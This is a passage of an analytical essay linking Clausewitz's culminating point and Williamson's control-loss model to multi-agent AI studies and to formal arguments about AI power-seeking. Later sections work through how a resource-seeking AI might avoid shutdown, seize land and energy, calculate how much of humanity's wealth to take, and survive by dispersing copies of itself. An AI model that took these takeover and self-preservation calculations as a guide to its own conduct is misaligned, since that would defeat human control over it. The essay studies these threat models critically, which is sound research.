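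Kennedy's argument works better for the Soviet Union, which had a smaller economy and spent a far larger share of it on its armed forces. But Kennedy doesn't say by when an overstretched power should decline, or how much spending is too much. If a power stays on top for another thirty years, a defender of the argument can always call it an exception or say that its decline is still to come.

### Growth that stops and growth that reverses

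Reaching its limit does not by itself cause Gilpin's state to lose territory. At five provinces it has a surplus of 20, which it can save or use to defend them. It may start losing territory if its costs rise and it refuses to give anything up, or if it has expanded so far that it has no reserve left for a bad year. The state with nine provinces has no such reserve, so it must pay for any new expense from home.

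The Roman Empire lasted for centuries after it had largely stopped growing. It lost three legions in the Teutoburg Forest in AD 9 and soon gave up trying to conquer Germany east of the Rhine. The river remained its frontier for most of the next four centuries. Rome later conquered some other territory, including Britain, but abandoned conquests that proved too hard to hold. In 117 Hadrian gave up Mesopotamia, which his predecessor Trajan had only just taken. Retreating early from one province probably helped Rome keep the rest.

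The Soviet Union lost its East European empire in 1989 without a military defeat there. It had stopped expanding in Europe decades earlier, and the cost of holding the empire had grown until Soviet leaders no longer thought it worth defending. This reversal fits Gilpin's argument better than Clausewitz's, because no counterattack caused it.

Profitable conquests can be reversed too. Occupied Europe was paying for a quarter or more of Germany's war when the Allies landed in Normandy, and Germany lost all of that territory within a year. To keep the countries it had beaten, Germany also had to hold off the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, which together had far greater resources.

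## Control loss in large organisations

Germany lost occupied Europe to stronger enemies, but a large empire or firm can lose much of the value of what it owns without any enemy. One person cannot run such an organisation alone, so the leader has to leave most decisions to subordinates, who may misunderstand orders, act too late or pursue their own goals. Control loss is the share of the leader's intentions that disappears in this way as orders and information pass through layers of subordinates.

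### Rulers and distant commanders

Clausewitz touches on the problem in Book VIII of *On War*. He thinks the government should set the main lines of a war, so he advises rulers to give the commander-in-chief a seat in the cabinet. He says this works only if the government stays near the fighting, because otherwise it and the commander cannot settle anything without "a serious waste of time". He praises the Emperor of Austria for staying close in 1809, and the allied sovereigns for doing so from 1813 to 1815. Austria lost the war of 1809, however, so being close does not guarantee success. He also warns against copying Lazare Carnot, who managed the French war effort from Paris in the 1790s, because that method needed a system of terror.

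The conquest of Mexico shows how much a distant commander can do on his own initiative. In 1518 Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, chose Hernán Cortés to lead an expedition to explore and trade. Velázquez soon became suspicious of Cortés and tried to replace him, but Cortés sailed anyway. On the Mexican coast Cortés's men founded a town, and its council appointed him to act directly in the king's name. In 1520 Velázquez sent about a thousand men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited most of his soldiers.

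Cortés also had trouble controlling his deputy. While he was away dealing with Narváez, Pedro de Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles at a festival in the capital. The massacre helped set off the uprising that drove the Spaniards out.

The king made Cortés governor in 1522 because his disobedience had won the crown an empire. Velázquez, who had helped pay for the expedition, got almost nothing. Control loss can therefore enlarge a holding as well as limit it.

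### Why one firm does not produce everything

Firms also stop growing, although they face no garrisons or sieges. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm does not carry on all production. He argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

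A firm should then expand until organising one more transaction costs as much inside the firm as it would on the market or in another firm. Coase expected the inside cost to rise with size, because a manager with more to organise makes worse use of people and materials. He thought the losses would be greater when the work is spread over more places, is more varied, or involves prices that change often. Economists already called this "diminishing returns to management".

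In Gilpin's account, a state stops expanding for the same reason, when adding another province would use more resources than it would bring in. But a firm can often buy what it needs from businesses it does not own, so it gives up less by stopping than a state does.

Coase thought the telephone and the telegraph would tend to make firms larger by making it cheaper to direct people far away. He added in a note that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of directing people. Coase says little about why a manager's performance should get worse as a firm grows, which Oliver Williamson tried to explain with a model in 1967.

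### Williamson's model

Williamson started from how messages change as people pass them on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had asked people to repeat stories along a chain, and found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. In one of his chains, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and the first drawing was an owl while the last was recognisably a cat. A large firm depends on chains like this for its orders and reports. Boulding, who devised the loss-of-strength gradient, had said in a lecture that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

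van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote Williamson's argument at length and restate his model. Suppose each layer carries out a fraction *r* of what the layer above intends. With *n* layers there are *n* − 1 steps from top to bottom, so the workers carry out

*r*^(*n* − 1)

of what the head of the firm intends. If *r* is 0.9 and there are six layers, this is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

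To see how this leads to a best size, suppose each manager has five subordinates. A worker who did exactly what the head intended would produce goods worth 100 a day. He costs 50 a day, including his share of the managers' pay. (In Williamson's version, pay rises with each layer.) With *r* at 0.9, the results are:

| Layers | Workers | Intentions carried out | Profit per worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
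| 4 | 125 | 73% | 22.9 | 2,900 |
| 5 | 625 | 66% | 15.6 | 9,800 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 59% | 9.0 | 28,300 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 53% | 3.1 | 49,100 |
| 8 | 78,125 | 48% | −2.2 | −169,600 |

Total profit is highest at seven layers, although profit per worker falls from the first layer of management onward. The same 15,625 workers would earn about 244,000, five times as much, if they were split into 25 firms of 625. Coase's argument implies that one large firm makes sense only if coordinating the 25 firms through a market would cost more than the difference.

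The best size depends heavily on *r*. In this example it is 25 workers if *r* is 0.8, and 1.2 billion if *r* is 0.95. The model gives a good reason to expect a limit, but it is of little use for estimating where the limit is unless *r* is measured precisely.

### Ways of raising *r*

Firms can change *r* or reduce the number of times it applies. A wider span of control, meaning more subordinates per manager, requires fewer layers but leaves managers less time for each subordinate. Three steps at an *r* of 0.9 preserve 73 per cent, so a firm with two steps preserves more as long as its *r* stays above about 0.85.

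Williamson later argued that large firms do better when they split into divisions that run their own daily affairs and answer to head office for their results. Head office then sends fewer detailed orders, so less gets lost on the way down. But division heads gain more room to pursue their own ends.

A second channel of information can also help. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's model to simulate dual hierarchies, mentoring and closer ties between superiors and subordinates in organisations with 3 to 11 levels. As a rough illustration, a report with a 59 per cent chance of reaching the top intact along one chain has an 83 per cent chance of doing so along at least one of two independent chains, though the head of the organisation still has to recognise which version is right.

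Monitoring is the most disputed remedy. The economists Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that if workers cannot tell when their superiors are checking on them, the number of layers does not limit the size of a firm. The 2015 article rejects this and cites a mathematical refutation from 1981. Even if Calvo and Wellisz were right, surprise checks would mainly deter shirking, but Williamson's control loss also occurs when subordinates want what their superior wants and misunderstand.

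Honest mistakes do not have to accumulate as steadily as Williamson assumed, because people who receive a garbled order can sometimes correct it. A foreman who knows the work will notice that an order for 1,000 doors and 10 hinges must contain a mistake. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss a rival model in which supervision corrects errors, on the ground that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true, but a corrected copy can be closer to the original than the damaged copy it was made from.

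Their own simulation goes further than Williamson, suggesting that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They followed one superior and one subordinate through 100 rounds of orders and reports, and in eight of ten runs control collapsed suddenly. But the collapse depended on the assumption that a badly informed superior gets disproportionately bad answers. When they had assumed that the quality of the answers was simply proportional to how well informed the superior was, control rose and fell without collapsing. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about real organisations.

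### When more AI agents help

It is hard to reorganise a human firm while keeping everything else about it the same. Researchers can do this much more easily with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes using what economists know about how firms grow to understand how groups of agents scale.

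Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The nine models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

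| Task | Single agent's success | Change with independent agents | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Adding agents made almost no difference on average across all the teams and tasks (−0.3 per cent), because large gains and large losses cancelled out.

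Teams helped when agents could do parts of the job separately. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation while another read company filings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, though any agent could see both at once. Only a third agent did necessary work, and the team's messages took up computing budget that a single agent could have used for thinking.

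Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls this a practical rule rather than a universal principle. That seems right, since decentralised teams did 6 per cent better than the single agent in office work, even though the single agent already scored 63 per cent.

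### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from records of the agents' output. They do not measure how often teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, error growth no longer had a clear effect of its own on success.

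The coordinators caught some mistakes. Agents working alone lost track of relevant earlier information in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent in centralised teams. An extra layer can therefore preserve information as well as lose it, contrary to Williamson's assumption. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12 per cent, probably because their rules were the most complicated.

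Having to share information is also enough to make agents perform worse. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gave pairs of agents different views of problems that either agent could have solved alone, and the pairs did worse than the better of the two agents working alone. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of seven systems on more than 200 tasks, which identified 14 ways teams fail. Some also occur in human offices, such as unclear roles and nobody knowing when the job was finished. Fixing them took deeper changes than rewording the instructions.

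### A thousand agents

Kim and colleagues predicted that teams would face a hard limit beyond three or four agents, because the number of exchanges rises faster than the number of agents. This prediction holds only if the computing budget is fixed. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) fixed the time instead, giving between 1 and 1,024 agents, all running GPT-5.6-sol, six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without the internet.

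On the five hardest tasks in their benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 with 8, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. They tried 1,024 agents only on the document converter pandoc:

| Agents | Tests passed on pandoc | Gain per added agent (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | |
| 128 | 50.9% | 0.13 |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | 0.005 |

Each of the last 896 agents added about a thirtieth as much as the earlier ones. Whether they were worth adding depends on whether the user is short of time or money. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens (the units of text a model processes) in teams of about eight, though total use kept rising as teams grew.

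The Agensh teams had no coordinator, so nothing had to pass down a chain of command. A thousand agents form nearly 500,000 pairs, too many for every agent to talk to all the others. Instead, the agents announced what they were working on in a shared record and merged finished code into a common store. In the larger teams, some agents began to specialise in merging others' work, although all had received the same instructions. This is good evidence that a better structure can greatly raise the limit of delegation, at least for work that a computer can test.

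### Agents with different ends

Delegation gets harder when the agents serve different people. Paliskara and Namchittai (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five frontier AI models in 77 scenarios in which agents had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Teams in which each agent served one user did worse in all four settings than a single agent serving everyone. When the agents could not communicate, the teams failed completely in two of the settings. Letting them communicate helped, but they still did worse than the single agent.

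Control can also be lost when interests do not conflict. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told eight models to help one another in a setting where helping put them at no disadvantage, and found that the more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. OpenAI's o3 was among the poor performers. Explicit procedures and small incentives improved cooperation, and managers would hope to raise *r* in a human firm by similar means.

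### Would an AI create a stronger one?

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) argues that problems of delegation could restrain even a very capable AI. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over all the world's resources to make more of them. Its builders cannot stop it because it has become more powerful than they are. Gans, an economist, points out that the AI might face the same danger from any AI it built.

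In his model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has, at no cost. An agent loses control of an AI it switches on if the AI has different interests, wants more than its creator can spare, and is stronger. Gans then makes two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
- Gaining power takes an ability specifically for gaining power.

To become powerful, the paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on a specialist in gaining power. The specialist would soon become stronger than the paperclip AI and take all the resources for itself. The paperclip AI foresees that it would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It would still employ AIs for research, because in the model they gain no power. These AIs would not switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason. Without power, the paperclip AI could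 get resources only by trading for them.

The assumption about self-improvement is the weaker of the two. Gans defends it by appealing to the division of labour, which shows at most that specialists are faster. If an AI could also gain power slowly by itself, fear of its own creations would only delay it. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, which did not test self-improvement, a single agent often did as well as a team of specialists or better.

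Gaining power requires the ability to gain it, almost by definition, but it seems doubtful that only a dedicated specialist could have that ability. Research on software can reveal ways to break into computers, and research on materials can lead to weapons. An AI that traded successfully could also become rich enough to hire protection or buy influence. The research AIs that Gans treats as safe might therefore make their creator powerful, or threaten it themselves.

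His result also depends on betrayal being certain. Suppose the paperclip AI has 10 units of resources, and a stronger agent could gather 1,000 and then hand over either all of them or none. An AI that cares only about its average output should create that agent if the chance of loyalty is above 1 per cent. Velázquez took such a gamble twice, with Cortés and then with Narváez, and lost both times. Rulers still appoint generals despite the risk of betrayal, because they may lose everything anyway without an army.

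### Copies and shared goals

An AI might avoid the problem by copying itself. If both copies want as many paperclips as possible and neither cares which one makes them, their interests do not conflict and Gans's argument does not apply. He considers a similar solution, in which the AI builds a specialist whose goal is to gather resources and hand them over. He objects that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished and would know that switching itself off was irreversible, so it would go on gathering power and keep resources that its creator wanted.

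This reply works better against a specialist with a separate task than against an exact copy. Gans also assumes that an AI would find it as hard as people do to give its creations the right goal. People find it hard partly because they want many things they cannot fully describe. Making paperclips is a much simpler goal to pass on, and an AI that could read and copy its own program might not need to describe its goal at all.

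Copies might still diverge as they learn from different experiences. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies teams of cooperative agents that behave well individually. On safety-related tasks, these teams act differently from the same model working alone. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably restore the single agent's behaviour. This suggests that identical agents can together produce results that none of them would have produced alone, but it is only indirect evidence about the paperclip AI, because today's models do not pursue one fixed goal.

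Even perfectly loyal copies would make mistakes and misunderstand one another. If each layer carried out 99 per cent of what the layer above intended, an organisation with six layers would lose only 5 per cent of its leader's intentions, and one with 20 layers about 17 per cent. These losses would slow a large AI organisation without giving it a reason to stop growing. Gans's argument that it would stop depends on a conflict of goals between the AI and what it creates. He says the danger returns if an AI can improve while binding its later self to its original goal, and he leaves open whether it can.

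## Whether an AI would meet limits in acquiring resources

Even if an AI could improve itself without creating a rival, it might use up more resources holding what it took than it gained. The usual argument that an AI would gather resources is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources and survival. Stephen Omohundro made the case in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that looks for a cure for cancer could both do more with more energy, and neither could pursue its goal if someone switched it off.

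The thesis is about what would help an agent. The idea of a culminating point, which is about what an attacker can keep, conflicts with it only if gathering resources can leave an agent less able to pursue its goal than before.

### Cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the thesis into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its action may use them up, return them or produce more. The agent scores each region's final state and picks the plan with the highest total.

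They call a plan for one region a cheap lunch if it always returns the resources the agent puts in and at some point produces extra. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Strictly, the panels do not fit their definition, which requires that no single step reduce the agent's stock. The difference matters here because an invader also uses up strength before it gains any, and it may run out before the gains arrive.

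Suppose the agent does not care what happens in the region where people live. If that region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent would otherwise leave idle, then at least one of its best plans includes taking something there. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, then all its best plans include taking something there. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region a little, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

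Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently spoils the bit, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose people live in a region of 10 bits that the agent does not value, and the regions it does value contain 20 zeros. Without the people's region, it would burn 10 of its zeros to turn the other 10 into 1s. If it also burns the people's region, it needs to burn only 5 of its zeros and can turn the other 15 into 1s.

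People appear in this example only as the contents of a region. If they resisted, and overcoming them took 12 units of energy, the agent would end up with only 9 ones and would do better to leave them alone. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their agent would trade as long as trade yielded more than force. They think this would favour people only while the AI is not much stronger than humanity as a whole.

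Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results unsurprising. He compares the agents' indifference to people with his own indifference to the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. For agents that do care about people, the outcome depends on how much weight their designers give to the human region, and with enough weight the agent would move resources into it. This is a fair objection to treating the theorems as a forecast. But in the toy universe, an agent that values the human region still turns that region's bits into 1s, whatever the people there would prefer.

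### When more options cannot hurt

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model depends on the premise that "resources can only lead to more freedom of action", and they set up the model so that this is true. An unused resource stays available forever and needs no upkeep. The model also leaves out rivals, unless one assumes that the agent can already predict how they will react.

The mathematics behind the premise is simple. Let *A* be the set of options an agent has now and *B* a larger set that includes all of them. If *u* measures how good each option is, then

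max *u* over *A* ≤ max *u* over *B*.

An agent can ignore added options and choose what it would have chosen before, provided that every old option is still available with the same result, that finding the best option uses no time or resources, and that nobody treats the agent differently because it has more options.

Suppose an agent's best plan is worth 10. Taking over a site makes possible a plan worth 14, but guarding the site uses up 3, leaving 11. If taking the site also creates a 20 per cent chance that a rival will destroy everything the agent has, the new plan is worth only 8.8 on average. The inequality is still correct but no longer applies, because the agent can no longer carry on undisturbed with its old plan. It could do so only if it could give up the site without loss and its rivals then left it alone.

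Most of the causes of weakening that Clausewitz describes are failures of these conditions. The attacker in the corridor campaign gained soldiers as it advanced but lost freedom of action. An invader also cannot recover its earlier strength just by giving back the land it took.

### Power as a wider set of options

Much of the later formal work is about power in general, and resources are one source of power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general version, in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events. At any point in the tree, each plan still open to the agent gives each final outcome some probability. One point gives the agent more power than another if it offers every set of probabilities available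 at the other point, plus some that are not.

Tarsney then imagines drawing an agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome over another. Such an agent, choosing between two positions, is more likely to choose the one that is more powerful in this sense. It is almost certain to do so if that position widens the agent's options in every direction.

Tarsney uses this result to explain why survival is usually worth having. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which leads to the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Tarsney notes that this involves some idealisation, such as the assumption that others would treat an idle survivor as if it were gone, which an enemy may not do.

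He also accepts that real choices almost always close off some options while opening others, and he proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other it can raise the chance of any one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

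| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't tell which position gives an agent more useful power unless we know which kind of agent it is.

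The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Suppose such power is worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the agent can expect *v* if it makes no attempt. Trying benefits the agent on average only if its chance of success is greater than *v*. An agent that expects 0.1 without trying should accept a 0.2 chance of success, while one that expects 0.9 should refuse any chance below 0.9.

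Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting how AIs would behave in a world of many powerful rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life. Clausewitz's attackers lived in such a world. The military argument therefore applies best to an AI that would face opponents of comparable strength, which is also the case where the formal argument is weakest.

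### Having resources and pursuing them

A resource can be useful to an agent but not worth the effort of acquiring. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is not likely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its technology first, since that would only delay the milk. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, by contrast, only the final state counts, so spending time gathering resources is not in itself a disadvantage.

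Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices the agent would then make. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But over a series of choices, it is more likely to prefer actions that keep later choices open. Suppose the agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being the one it wants most, so there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent will wait on the first day.

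Gallow changes the game so that the agent can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. In this version, the preference for later choices makes the agent more likely to pull the trigger, so that preference is not a tendency to survive or to gather resources.

Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because Tarsney assumes that agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow allows them to care about how an outcome comes about as well. For example, an AI calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to collect more computers. If agents can have any such preference, it is much harder to show that most of them would want resources.

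Gallow is less convincing when he says that we cannot assume a superintelligent AI could acquire resources at little cost, because a cost is just something an agent does not want and we do not know the AI's desires. Whether boredom or risk is a cost does depend on what the agent wants. But an AI cannot use the same energy both to capture a power station and to pursue its goal, so almost any AI that uses energy would count the energy used in the capture as a cost. An outsider could therefore estimate part of the total cost without knowing the AI's goal.

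Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue those means.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim needs more support than the last. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

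Thorstad's main example of a missing step comes from the work of Turner and colleagues, who model shutdown as a state that an agent can never leave. Most ways of arranging a given set of rewards among the possible states put the best reward where the agent can reach it only by staying switched on, and so favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues then conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad replies that they give no extended argument for this.

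He also tests the counting method with an imaginary "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. So either people could make an AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a real agent would do. The second conclusion seems right, because developers do not choose an AI's goals by picking rewards at random.

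An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down might acquire more resources or hold back, depending on how it expected people to respond. If it expected them to leave a modest AI running but shut down one that was seizing power stations, it would have a reason not to seize them. If it expected people to replace it within a year whatever it did, it would have less to lose by seizing them.

### How much an AI would seize

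Gans also works out how much power an AI would gain if it could do so itself, without switching on a specialist. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1. The strong can still take from the weak without spending resources, but the AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. If it gains strength *y*, it gets everything owned by people ranked below *y*.

For example, let everyone own the same amount, with a total of 1, and let strength *s* cost *ks*²/2. At strength *y*, the AI's net gain is

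*y* − *ky*²/2.

The AI always gains 1 from one more unit of strength but loses *ky*, so it stops at *y* = 1/*k*. If *k* is below 1, it reaches the strongest person before that point and takes everything.

| *k* | Share of all resources the AI takes | Spent on power | Left for its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
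| 10 | 10% | 5% | 5% |

At *k* = 2 the AI meets a limit, but the weaker half of the population has lost everything. Even *k* = 10 would leave 800 million of the world's eight billion people with nothing. An economic limit on acquisition could therefore protect strong states and firms without protecting people who cannot defend themselves.

The partial limits also depend on how evenly resources are spread among people. If what people own rises in proportion to their strength, the AI's net gain is (1 − *k*/2)*y*², so it takes everything if *k* is below 2 and nothing if *k* is above 2. If *k* is just above 2, a small fall in the resources needed to gain power would lead an AI that would have taken nothing to take everything.

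Gans leaves out most of what stopped the attackers in earlier examples. The AI spends resources on its strength only once and never has to guard what it takes. If guarding its gains used up half of them, it would stop at 1/(2*k*), so it would take only half of all resources at *k* = 1. Gans also rules out alliances, so the AI never has to be stronger than several people together.

An AI might also stop acquiring resources because it had no use for more. For example, other resources would be worthless to an AI that could make paperclips only from certain metals. But Gans points out that it could invest in better technology until it could use almost anything. Bostrom argues that even an AI with a limited goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might keep using resources to check its count, because it could never be quite sure the count was correct. A designer could avoid this by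 telling the AI to stop once it was 99 per cent sure, if the AI reliably followed such an instruction.

### Energy, chips and distance

How hard it would be in practice for an AI to acquire resources depends on physical facts that the theorems leave out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that resources and freedom of action have instrumental value only under some conditions, which depend on the system and its constraints. They also stress that intelligence alone does not provide resources or access to the physical world.

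An AI's supplies are mainly electricity and computer chips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. A data centre that draws one gigawatt would therefore need about 43 square kilometres of solar panels that convert a fifth of the light into electricity. An AI that grew by building such centres would have to hold land, as an army does, or buy its power from people who held it.

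Distance would weaken an AI less than it weakens an army. A signal can cross half the world by optical cable in about a tenth of a second, so an AI could direct distant machines without the truck convoys that limited Rommel. Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient would be nearly flat for information, but still steep for chips, transformers and spare parts, which have to travel by ship and truck.

Communication delays would matter more to an AI that thinks faster. If it thought a hundred times as fast as a person, waiting a fifth of a second for a reply from the other side of the world would be like a person waiting 20 seconds. A signal takes roughly 10 to 35 minutes each way to the asteroid belt, so waiting for a reply would be like a person waiting one to five days. Distant machines would have to make most decisions themselves, and the AI could lose control of them.

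Robots are the most obvious shortage today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025. Most parts are not in short supply, but high-precision reducers, the gears that let a joint move slowly and exactly, limit production to about 500,000 a year. Output has recently doubled every six months. At that pace it would reach the limit in about two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. An AI that wanted more robots before then would depend on human factories.

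### Growing without taking anything

An army usually has to take land from somebody to expand, but an AI could grow a great deal on the hardware it already had. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how digital researchers could improve AI algorithms without more chips. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more researchers, who would improve the algorithms further.

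This growth continues by itself only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it yields only 0.7 of a doubling, an initial doubling of the researchers leads to further gains of 0.7 doublings, 0.49 and so on. Including the first, these add up to about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase, after which growth stops. 80,000 Hours reports that, based on estimates from past research, the value could be below one, but there is a good chance that it is higher. Even then, growth would continue only until something else ran short.

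Physical industry could grow in a similar way if robots built the factories that build robots. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from the others, and estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

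These projections rely on input-output tables, which record how industries buy from one another today, and an economy growing that fast might meet shortages absent from current trade. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the same method, defends annual doubling as a conservative estimate even under heavy regulation. It treats scarce raw materials as less of a barrier than thermodynamic limits on the speed of physical growth. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for doubling every week. The economy would grow about a thousandfold in ten years if it doubled yearly, but in ten weeks if it doubled weekly, so these estimates imply very different amounts of time to respond.

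If growth approached these rates, it could matter more than conquest. Suppose an AI, or a state that controlled it, had 1 per cent of the world's physical output and doubled it every year, while everyone else grew by 3 per cent. It would overtake the rest of the world combined in about seven years. Conquering a rival of equal size would gain it only as much as one year of growth, though conquest would also remove the rival. Fast growth is therefore a reason not to fight early, when a war could destroy the base of that growth.

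An AI that could build in deserts or in space would meet less resistance there than in cities. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plentiful energy elsewhere is not enough to keep an AI from taking the land people live on. An agent that can take both the energy and the land will do so, unless taking the land would use more resources than it yields.

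Their reply is correct but incomplete, because by their own figures the living things on that land are worth little as fuel. They put the chemical energy in plants and other living matter at about 100 million joules per square metre, which is only ten days' sunlight on the same ground. The land's lasting value is as a place for solar panels or factories. As long as similar ground was available without a fight, even a fairly small effort to overcome human resistance might be enough to make inhabited land not worth taking.

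This protection could disappear as the AI grew. Free resources would make the AI stronger, and in Gans's terms a stronger AI might face a lower *k*, so land that was not worth seizing at first could become worth seizing later.

### Protecting dispersed hardware

An AI's data centres, power lines and chip factories would be as exposed to raids as the captured towns and bridges along an army's line of communication. If it takes 10 guards to stop a raid and the raiders can choose among 100 sites, the AI needs 1,000 guards. Putting everything in one place would reduce the number to 10, but then one successful raid would be a disaster.

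Copying would make it much easier for an AI to survive. Suppose an AI stores copies of itself at ten sites, each with an independent, even chance of escaping destruction. The probability that at least one copy survives is 99.9 per cent. An army cannot restore a veteran division from a backup. But a stored copy does nothing until it has chips and power to run on, and on average half of the sites would be destroyed, so the AI would lose half its strength even though it kept its abilities.

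The calculation also depends on the copies failing independently. Identical copies have the same flaws, so an attack that worked on one might work on all of them. An AI could protect itself by making its copies different, but then they might also pursue different goals.

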